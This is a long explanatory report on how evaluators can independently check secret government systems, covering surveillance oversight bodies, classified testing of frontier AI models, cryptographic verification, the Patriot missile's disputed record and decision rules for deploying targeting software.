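Stopping the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway had been one of the most cited successes of the telephone records programme. The NSA found the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI identified him and followed him to New York. The telephone records supplied one unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI had already connected to the plot. It would be true to write on a briefing slide that the programme had "contributed", but the plot would have failed without the programme.

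The one new suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who was convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. An NSA tip prompted the FBI to investigate his number. But the bureau had investigated him before, and the board thought agents might well have noticed without the tip that the number linked several open cases. In 2020 the appeals judges in his case read the classified record themselves and wrote that it was inconsistent with any impression officials had given that the telephone records produced the evidence against him.

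The agencies had chosen the 12 cases and had every reason to list their best successes, so the claim's failure on those cases strengthens the conclusion. Letting the agencies choose would normally be a serious flaw, because if all 12 cases had held up, the board would have learned little about how often the programme helped.

The board acknowledged a weakness in its method. Intelligence is built from many small pieces, so a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive one. Ruling out American contacts can also save investigators time. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations, and the board published their statements with the report. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

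The board did well on most of the tests. Its members held staggered six-year terms. They read classified court opinions and inspectors' reports and saw the system demonstrated at the NSA. They showed the agencies draft factual passages on the programme's effectiveness, without the conclusions, so that officials could correct mistakes. A near-final draft of the conclusions went to the White House 20 days before publication, but Medine testified that nobody outside the board reviewed the substance and that the check for secrets changed neither the analysis nor the recommendations. He was vouching for his own board, but a report that called for the programme to end is unlikely to have been edited in the programme's favour.

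A right of access is of little use if the evaluators' posts are empty or nobody asks them to investigate. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but it had no quorum until August 2012 and no chairman until May 2013, days before the leak. Senators asked it to investigate only after the newspapers had published.

### Which overseers could do this now

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Who can dismiss them | A limit on its work |
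|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | President, with Senate approval | President, who must give Congress reasons | Depends on the services for ranges, crews and data |
| Pentagon's inspector general | President, with Senate approval | President, after 30 days' notice with reasons | The secretary may halt an audit on security grounds and must tell Congress |
| GAO | President, with Senate approval | Congress only | Intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests |
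| PCLOB | President, with Senate approval | In dispute in the courts | Covers counterterrorism only |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister, on senior judges' advice | Prime minister, normally only if both Houses of Parliament agree | The prime minister may cut passages from the annual report |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | Government, from names parliament puts forward | Government, on grounds set by law | Secret details stay out of its public reports |

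A statute describes only what a body may do, so an evaluator should also check how many people work there and who has left.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the services buying a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated other testing and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The office kept its legal powers, but with half the staff it can examine far fewer systems in depth.

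Inspectors general work inside departments and have broad rights to see records. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, so the law did not keep the inspectors in their jobs.

The GAO, whose auditors disputed the F-117's reported hit rate, has the strongest protection against dismissal. Its head serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove them, so the agency's independence depends heavily on who is appointed. The current nominee, Eric Ueland, is deputy director of the White House budget office, which GAO audits. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process by which Congress helps choose GAO's head, according to *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*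 (Heckman, 2026). *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), from the Washington watchdog group POGO, warns of 15 years of risk to the agency's independence. Ueland replied, "I'm not here as a plant," as Heckman and Newhouse (2026) report in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*. By 1 December the committee had advanced him, but Senator Thom Tillis was keeping him out of a vote on a group of nominees, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). If the Senate confirms him, the audits GAO opens or drops will be better evidence of how he behaves in office than his last job.

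PCLOB is in the worst condition. President Trump removed its Democratic members in 2025, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the removed members sued. Their *Complaint* (2025) argues that members cannot give Congress candid advice if they could be removed for criticizing the executive. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, kept them out while the case continued. It reasoned that wrongly shielding the president's appointees from his oversight cuts a link between voters and the government.

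An evaluator whom the president can dismiss at will is poorly placed to tell the public that the president's programme has failed, though the constitutional argument is a serious one. The appeals judges paused the case while the Supreme Court considered a similar dismissal in Trump v. Slaughter (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Supreme Court's ruling ended removal protections at independent agencies, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times (*One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off*, 2026). In November, James was still urging the appeals court to protect this board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

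Its staff have continued to publish. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from April, lists Williams as the only board member and concludes that the programme is highly valuable. Williams published an article urging Congress to renew the programme, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. A spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024.

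Boards with a quorum had also found Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023, so the favourable verdict is not itself a sign of bias. The FBI searched the Section 702 data for Americans more than 57,000 times in 2023 but only 7,413 times in 2025, and the staff suggested in the report that agents' hesitation could cause them to miss threats. But the number would also have fallen if agents had only stopped making improper searches. To tell which happened, a reviewer would need a random sample of investigations in which agents could have searched and did not.

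Britain's commissioner is a senior judge whose office approves surveillance warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Doing both gives the inspectors detailed knowledge, but the office partly reviews its own decisions. The commissioner appoints a Technology Advisory Panel to advise on how technical change affects surveillance and privacy. A 2024 law lets the commissioner appoint deputies to share the work.

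The Dutch committee's inspectors can search the intelligence services' computer systems directly, so they don't have to rely on staff to select the files. Since July 2024 the committee has been able to halt certain cyber operations, though the services can appeal to a court. Most of the other bodies can only make recommendations. An evaluator should also read a body's mandate before relying on its independence. The British and Dutch overseers supervise intelligence powers, so neither would be the natural body to check a battlefield targeting system.

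### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the United States set up a classified test of AI models themselves, not of their secret deployments. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design two things.

The order provides for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

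The test therefore measures how capable a model is at tasks such as finding flaws in software. A model could score highly and still misidentify trucks, so an operator's statement that its system runs on a federally tested model is not evidence that the system is accurate. The 30 days are also counted back from a release date, and a model that a company uses only internally has no release date.

The arrangement is weak by the tests of independence. Developers decide whether to submit a model, and the NSA, which carries out cyber operations itself, decides what qualifies. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order requires no public report or outside evaluator. Testers also face a possible conflict of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a companion presidential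 memorandum directs the government to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, so the agencies that test models also want to use them.

There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A published set of hacking tests could help criminals choose or improve their tools, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Developers could also train their models on published questions. Companies may reveal more about an unreleased model if they trust that rivals will not see the information.

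None of this requires keeping the whole process secret. By August the White House had finished the framework but had not released it. Without it, customers could not know what a passing result meant, and smaller developers could not tell whether officials applied the rules consistently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly commented on a draft, so some of the companies under test had seen more of the rules than the public. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Five Democratic senators asked for a public framework, suggested a classified annex for anything sensitive, and asked whether independent experts would take part.

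Their suggestion would work for most classified tests. The government can withhold the tasks and still publish the test's purpose, the number of tasks, the reason for the threshold, the model's version and the range of uncertainty.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short (an earlier draft of the order allowed 90), and that a store of sensitive model details would attract spies. The order relies on existing budgets. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from a law institute critical of the administration, adds that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The institute also doubts how voluntary the process is, because that June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models before the testing could have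 begun.

### What suppliers and invited reviewers can see

The company that makes a model knows it best but may lack the information to evaluate its secret use. It can usually see what customers ask on its ordinary commercial service and look for misuse, but on an isolated classified network it sees nothing unless the customer passes records back. It knows which version it delivered and how that version did in its own tests. It may not know what instructions the operator added, what data the model reads, or what officers did with the answers.

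When a supplier bans certain uses, it relies on a promise from the customer that it may have no way to check. An evaluator should ask the supplier what logs it receives, who chose them, and whether it has ever found a breach. If the supplier gets no logs, its statement that it is not aware of any misuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

Giving suppliers more access creates problems because they want their contracts renewed and a government may not want a company inside its operations. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One federal court found a designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November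 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Suppliers now have a reason to be careful about pressing to see classified use.

Some AI companies let outsiders examine their secrets, including unreleased models, under confidentiality agreements. The American standards agency NIST arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements did not provide for public reports on the testing or cover every leading developer.

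When the research group METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it saw confidential information about how the company had trained the model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public report. Disclosing this is good practice because readers can take the company's veto into account, but they still cannot know what METR would have written without it. A better agreement lets the company remove trade secrets, requires a marker at each removal, and lets the reviewer state whether the removals change the conclusion.

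### Checking secrets without revealing them

Some technical methods let an evaluator check part of an operator's account while seeing little or none of the secret material. These methods can reduce how much the evaluator and operator have to trust each other.

A cryptographic hash is a standard formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The operator hashes each day's records and gives the result to an outside body that same day. A year later, a cleared evaluator hashes the records again. If the strings match, nobody has altered the records since.

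The operator should add a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, if the only possible entries are "flagged" and "not flagged", an outsider can fingerprint both and see which one matches. The operator should also number the records, because a fingerprint can't reveal a case that staff never entered. The operator can combine the records' fingerprints in pairs until a single fingerprint covers a million records, and can later prove that one record was among them by disclosing about 20 other fingerprints.

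The same method lets two sides that distrust each other draw a random sample:

1. The operator fingerprints a log of 10,000 cases and hands over the result.
2. It picks a secret number, say 7,312, and hands over that number's fingerprint, made with a long random string.
3. The evaluator announces a number, say 5,904.
4. The operator reveals its number, and the evaluator checks it against the fingerprint.
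5. They add the two numbers, drop anything above 10,000, and feed the result, 3,216, into an agreed program that selects the cases.

Neither side can steer the draw, because each fixed its number without knowing the other's. If the operator refuses to reveal its number at step 4, the evaluator should report that as a refusal to be tested.

A secure computing environment keeps the model hidden from the evaluator and the test answers hidden from the operator. The evaluator brings test cases and a scoring program to a locked-down computer that holds the model. The computer releases only agreed results, such as the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Some chips can also sign a statement of exactly which software they ran, so the operator can't secretly substitute a better model.

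Totals can still reveal secrets. If a group of 500 people includes 41 who were flagged, and the same group without one man includes 40, the system flagged that man. The operator can reasonably limit the number of questions or refuse totals for nearly identical groups. The evaluator also needs evidence that the tested model is the one in use, for example by comparing its fingerprint with those in the operational logs. Flaws in the chip could also defeat the protection.

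Arms control inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a pass-or-fail inspection that compares the object with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through each.

Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 through to another. The host country secretly preloads the detectors with counts of 700 and 300, so after the exposure both read 1,000. The inspector learns only that the readings are equal. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to the first detector would make it read 1,150.

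The host could cheat by preloading detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sealed sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, this random choice exposes the cheating half the time. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

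Cryptographers have developed comparable proofs for software. In principle, an operator could prove that a sealed model agreed with at least 90 percent of the labels in a sealed test set, without disclosing the model, the cases or the labels. For large models, producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than running the test. The proof also would not show whether the system scored 90.1 percent or 99.

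None of these methods can show that a label was true. Suppose staff had recorded a civil defence worker in Gaza as a "Hamas operative", and Lavender had flagged him. The fingerprint would confirm that nobody changed the record, the secure computer would correctly count the flag as a success, and the proof would pass. Warhead inspectors have the same problem, because their comparison only works if the reference warhead is genuine. One remedy is to pick the reference at random from missiles in service, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes. For an AI system, someone with a clearance still has to take a random sample of the cases and find out who the people were.

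### Capture, borrowed expertise and suppressed dissent

An evaluator can pass the formal tests when appointed and become less independent later. Reviewers who work beside an agency for years may come to share its view of what is normal, a process called capture. They may also hope for a job there. Non-renewable terms and a waiting period before joining the operator or its suppliers reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but the term limits also force out people who have just learned how the system works.

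A second cleared team can measure capture by judging a random 100 of the evaluator's past cases again, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator accepted 95 of the operator's claims and the new team accepts 80, the two teams should review the cases where they disagree. If the evaluator took the operator's word on thin evidence in most of the 15 extra acceptances, it has probably become too trusting.

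Expertise is harder to keep independent, because the people who best understand a secret system usually work for its operator. A reviewer who can't read the code has to accept their explanation of it. Former judges of the secret court that approves American surveillance told PCLOB that they were comfortable hearing only government lawyers on individual requests, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them judge new programmes. The board recommended that cleared outside lawyers argue the other side and that the court consult independent technical experts more often. Congress created a panel of such advisers in 2015. The court decides when to call on them, so the panel can't help with problems the judges don't notice.

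Britain's technology panel addresses the same weakness by giving the commissioner his own scientific advisers. They are most useful when they can test the system themselves. For example, if an evaluator is told that a software update fixed an error, the evaluator's own expert should run the old cases through both versions of the software.

Disagreement inside a review is valuable evidence, but it is often removed before publication. The first version of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) sat within the White House. Officials heavily edited its first report, one member resigned, and Congress responded in 2007 by making the board independent, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Independence ended the editing, but seats still went unfilled, and by March 2017 the board was down to one part-time member,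 as it is again in 2026.

Resigning in protest can alert the public, but it also removes the critic from the oversight body. Bert Hubert, the technical expert on the Dutch panel that approves intelligence operations in advance, resigned in 2022 over a bill that he said would weaken the panel's scrutiny of hacking. A signed dissent, like those of Brand and Cook, lets a member object without leaving. The evaluator should also keep every draft and record each change the operator requested, along with the reason. It should have a legal route to take disputes to a legislative committee.

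Secrecy may still prevent the evaluator from publishing case details. Before the work begins, the agreement should guarantee that the evaluator can publish four numbers: how many cases they drew, how many files the operator refused to show them, how many of the remaining cases were wrong, and how many they could not resolve.

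## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or stop

After an evaluator has measured a secret system's errors, the ninth step is to decide, on incomplete evidence, what the operator may do with the system, and to put the verdict in writing. The decision should cover one use at a time, because an error rate that is acceptable for choosing which files to read can be far too high for choosing whom to bomb.

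### Grading the evidence: the Patriot missile in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews fired Patriot missiles at the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. In February 1992, the Army's Patriot project manager reported success against about 70 percent of the Scuds that had threatened protected areas. Success meant that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside the protected area.

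GAO traced the figure to two documents and found that neither supported it. One was a spreadsheet that an Army officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several instances, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft laboratory report that covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, but some units had never looked. The laboratory's one engineer reached the sites days or weeks later, and by then troops had often filled in the craters.

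The project office had noticed some of these problems itself. It held back the briefing from Army headquarters and began a new assessment, but the later figures still depended on how much evidence each assessor required:

| Assessment in 1992 | Share of engagements | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager, February | About 70% (over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel) | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted |
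| Army's revised estimate | About 52% | Warhead destroyed |
| GAO, September | About 25% | Strong or weaker evidence of a destroyed warhead |
| GAO, September | About 9% | Strong evidence only |

Strong evidence included a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments. Weaker evidence included radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The summary of GAO's September report describes the 9 percent as a share of launches in one sentence and of engagements in another. These shares differ because crews typically fired two missiles at each Scud. The table treats the 9 percent as a share of engagements, as the summary does for the weaker evidence.

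GAO concluded that the data could not prove whether the Patriot succeeded or failed, so the 9 percent is not its success rate. The example below uses invented percentages to show why. It starts from an even chance that one Patriot destroyed its target and shows how each kind of evidence would affect an evaluator's estimate.

| Evidence | Chance after a hit | Chance after a miss | Updated from 50% |
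|---|---|---|---|
| Someone recovers a Scud with Patriot fragments in it | 20% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Nobody recovers such a Scud | 80% | 99.5% | 45% |
| A careful search finds no crater | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Radar shows a close pass | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Nobody searches for a crater | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A wreck with fragments in it is nearly conclusive evidence of a hit. Most hits would leave no such wreck, so not finding one barely changes the estimate. The absence of strong evidence counts heavily against a claim only if a success would usually have produced that evidence and someone looked for it.

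Any evidence of success, including an operator's report, is weaker the more often it would also turn up after a failure. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed as duds, so a broken Scud with a dud warhead was weaker evidence of a hit than it seemed.

Critics have to meet the same standard. A professor who studied about 140 television videos concluded that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads. When GAO (1992) examined his evidence, experts from universities, industry and government said the videos were too poor to show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit, so his claim was unproven, like the Army's.

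### One system, several decisions

The hypothetical screening system from the section on sampling flagged 1,000 of 100,000 people as members of an armed group. Independent reviewers estimated its precision at 70 percent and its recall at between 43 and 75 percent.

Whether to act on a flag depends on how much good a correct action does and how much harm a wrong one does. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

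*precision > C / (B + C)*

Here *B* is the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* is the harm of acting on a wrong one, in the same units. If *B* and *C* are equal, the system needs a precision above 50 percent. If *C* is three times *B*, it needs more than 75 percent.

| What a flag leads to | Harm of a wrong action relative to the benefit of a right one | Precision needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
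| An analyst reads the person's file | 0.05 | 5% | Deploy |
| Police arrest the person | 3 | 75% | Restrict: no arrest on a flag alone |
| Aircraft strike the person | 50 | 98% | Stop |

Someone has to make and sign the value judgments in the middle column. The evaluator can then check how much each verdict depends on them. The 95 percent interval for precision runs from 63 to 76 percent. Reading files passes and striking fails at both ends of that interval, so only the verdict on arrests could change with a larger sample.

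The system is useful for guiding further inquiry. If each inquiry takes ten hours, working through the flags would require about 14 hours for each member found, compared with about 600 to 1,100 hours if people were picked at random, depending on the system's true recall. The 300 people wrongly flagged still lose some privacy.

If the same list went straight to a strike cell, about 300 of the 1,000 people attacked would not be members, and bystanders could also be harmed. Even among members, not everyone is a lawful target, as the dispute over Lavender showed. The formula can therefore be used to reject a strike but not to establish that one is lawful.

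An operator may answer that analysts check every name. Suppose the analysts confirm 95 percent of the 700 real members and reject 80 percent of the 300 wrong names. They would approve 665 members and 60 other people, a precision of 92 percent. To reach 98 percent, they would have to reject about 286 of the 300 wrong names. That is possible if they have separate evidence and enough time, but very unlikely if they spend 20 seconds per name on the same phone records that produced the flag. The evaluator should therefore measure the precision of the approved list before allowing this use.

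Recall matters most when the system replaces another method. Suppose the agency's current manual screening finds 60 percent of members. It would find about 560 if the total is 940 and about 970 if the total is 1,610. The software finds about 700. Both totals fit the evidence, so the software could find more members than manual screening or fewer, and the evaluator can approve it as an addition but not yet as a replacement. Staff should also not treat unflagged people as cleared, because between 240 and 910 of them are members.

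### What American rules require

An American evaluator's decision has to fit four sets of rules, which pull in different directions:

| Rules | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic testing, and two senior reviews for some autonomous weapons | Monitoring, and new tests after changes |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | New models within 30 days of public release, and a board that can waive testing rules | Monthly reports on speed |
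| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Standard test methods and an updated directive | Yearly review of the directive |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | A standard framework for assessing models | Assessment of models already in use |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Both need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must also review and approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate chapter on testing.

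The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its standards are "sufficient confidence" and unintended engagements at "acceptable levels", so the reviewers must decide what error rate is acceptable. An evaluator should ask them to write that rate down.

Targeting software may fall outside the directive. The directive covers only weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that alert operators to possible targets or rank selected ones. If software such as Maven is part of a weapon system, it needs the testing but not the senior reviews. If it is only an information system, the directive requires neither. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring such software under the directive, but it could also subject a lot of ordinary map and database software to weapons rules.

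The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy on 9 January that favours speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the strategy makes deployment of the latest models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute, including those on testing. Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the board may be able to waive it. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy also treats cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", though neither measures error.

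In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that staff can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, which they cannot do if nobody records the outcomes. Kane and Chaudhry are only partly right to criticise the memorandum for naming no office to carry out this assurance work and for demanding new models within a month. It makes the secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence responsible for standard test methods. It also asks for models "without delay"; the 30-day figure comes from the January strategy.

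The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid update could compress testing. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public, so an evaluator can cite only the 2023 text. The test methods were due about a month after the directive's deadline, but officials may keep them classified.

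The defence act deals more directly with assessment. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the text the House passed that December. Section 1533 creates a team to build a standard framework for assessing AI models in use or under consideration. Section 1513 covers security, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and section 6603 calls for testing standards in the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's chief AI officer leads the section 1533 team and, under the January strategy, is also responsible for measuring how quickly AI reaches users, so the framework could become another form of self-grading.

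The department also lacks people to do the work, which weakens rules that require independent testing. By April 2026 it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, according to Oliverio, and the council that coordinates them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts at the operational test office left the remaining officers with more programmes than they could handle, some outside their expertise. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's list covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route in February.

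Congress may strengthen the rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the 2027 defence act that would write the directive's review process into law. The board would then probably no longer be able to waive it. The draft would also require records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. An evaluator should check which of these provisions remain in the final act.

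### When nobody can verify the system

Sometimes somebody has to decide whether to use a system before an evaluator can establish whether it works. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

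The Patriot is a good example for his side. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Patriot could not engage Iraq's longer-range Scuds. The Army and its contractor produced a software change in less than a week. A long test programme could have left the region's cities and bases without missile defence.

The Patriot also supports the case for restricting a system while a fault is being fixed. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how a software error made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. A battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and failed to intercept it. Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data showing the loss of accuracy. The Army could have limited continuous running time with little disruption while engineers corrected the software.

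Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She also said testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for a group of contracts with AI companies. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has established how it fails.

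The disagreement turns largely on whether anyone would notice a failure after deployment. Suppose a system has an even chance of working. If it works, it saves ten lives a month, and if it fails, it costs ten. The operator can deploy it at once or spend three months on a test that 90 percent of working systems and 20 percent of failing ones pass. Over two years, the expected results are:

| Choice | If staff detect a failure after two months and stop | If nobody ever detects a failure |
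|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 110 lives saved | 0 |
| Test first, deploy after a pass | 93 lives saved | 74 lives saved |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

With good detection, deploying at once is better, as Hegseth's side argues, because three months of delay do more harm than two months of a bad system. Without good detection, testing first is far better, because a failing system does harm for the full two years. Refusing to deploy is never the best choice with these numbers, but it would be if a failing system caused 50 deaths a month and nobody could detect the failure. Testing first would then lose about 10 lives, and deploying at once would lose 480.

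Secret systems whose operators grade themselves mostly belong in the right-hand column. An unverified system should therefore be limited by default to uses where people would notice a mistake and could undo it, such as suggesting where a drone should look next. An operator who wants a wider use should first build a way to detect failures. In an emergency with no alternative, as in August 1990, a commander may reasonably deploy first but should start recording results the same day. GAO found that the Army had collected no performance data on the Patriot, so nobody could later settle the argument over how well it had worked.

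### What the verdict contains

The evaluator writes the verdict and signs it, so that nobody can later turn "approved for sorting files" into "approved". For the screening system, it might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | "90 percent of the people the system flags are members" |
| System tested | Version 4.2, at the threshold in use from January to March |
| Who graded it | Two outside reviewers who could not see the flags, with a third for disputes |
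| Result | Precision 63–76%, recall 43–75%; the claim is wrong |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for precision; weak for recall, which depends on ten files |
| Untested conditions | People without phones; deliberate deception; any other region |
| Decision | Use for choosing files to read. No arrest or strike on a flag alone. No clearing of unflagged people |
| Dissent | One reviewer would reject every disputed file, which lowers precision to 62.5% |
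| Stopping condition | Reviewers confirm fewer than 28 of 50 flags in a weekly random sample |
| Expiry | 30 June, or any change to the model, threshold or data |

Evaluators should say specifically which conditions have not been tested. The Patriot crew at Dhahran would have known what to worry about if they had been told, "Nobody has tested the system after more than eight hours of continuous running." A warning that "performance may vary" would have been true but too vague to help them.

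A stopping condition needs a numerical threshold, a person with the power to stop the system, and a check on how often it will stop a sound system by mistake. If precision stays at 70 percent, a rule that stops the system after any week with fewer than 28 confirmations will be triggered by chance in about one week out of 80. If precision falls to 50 percent, the same rule has a 76 percent chance of stopping the system in the first week and a 94 percent chance within two. A higher threshold would catch problems sooner but also stop a sound system more often. The operator should need the evaluator's agreement to restart the system, because otherwise it may dismiss each stop as bad luck.

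The expiry date conflicts with the 30-day target. If an agency replaces its model every month and a full evaluation takes three months, each verdict will apply to a model no longer in use. The old verdict can still apply if the new version matches the old one's results on the short test that follows every update. Otherwise, the agency should keep the old version until someone has fully tested the new one.

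Sometimes evaluators have to conclude that the evidence cannot settle the claim. GAO did so in the title of its September 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. Evaluators who reach this conclusion should list the missing records, name who could have kept them, and state which uses are off limits until those records exist.

The public summary can leave out the target, the data sources and the methods. For the screening system, four sentences would be enough: "An intelligence agency uses software to choose which files its staff read. Outside reviewers found that between 63 and 76 percent of the people the software flagged were correctly identified, while the agency had claimed 90 percent. The software missed at least a quarter of the people it was meant to find, and possibly more than half. The agency may not arrest or attack anyone because of a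 flag alone, and its approval to use the software ends on 30 June."
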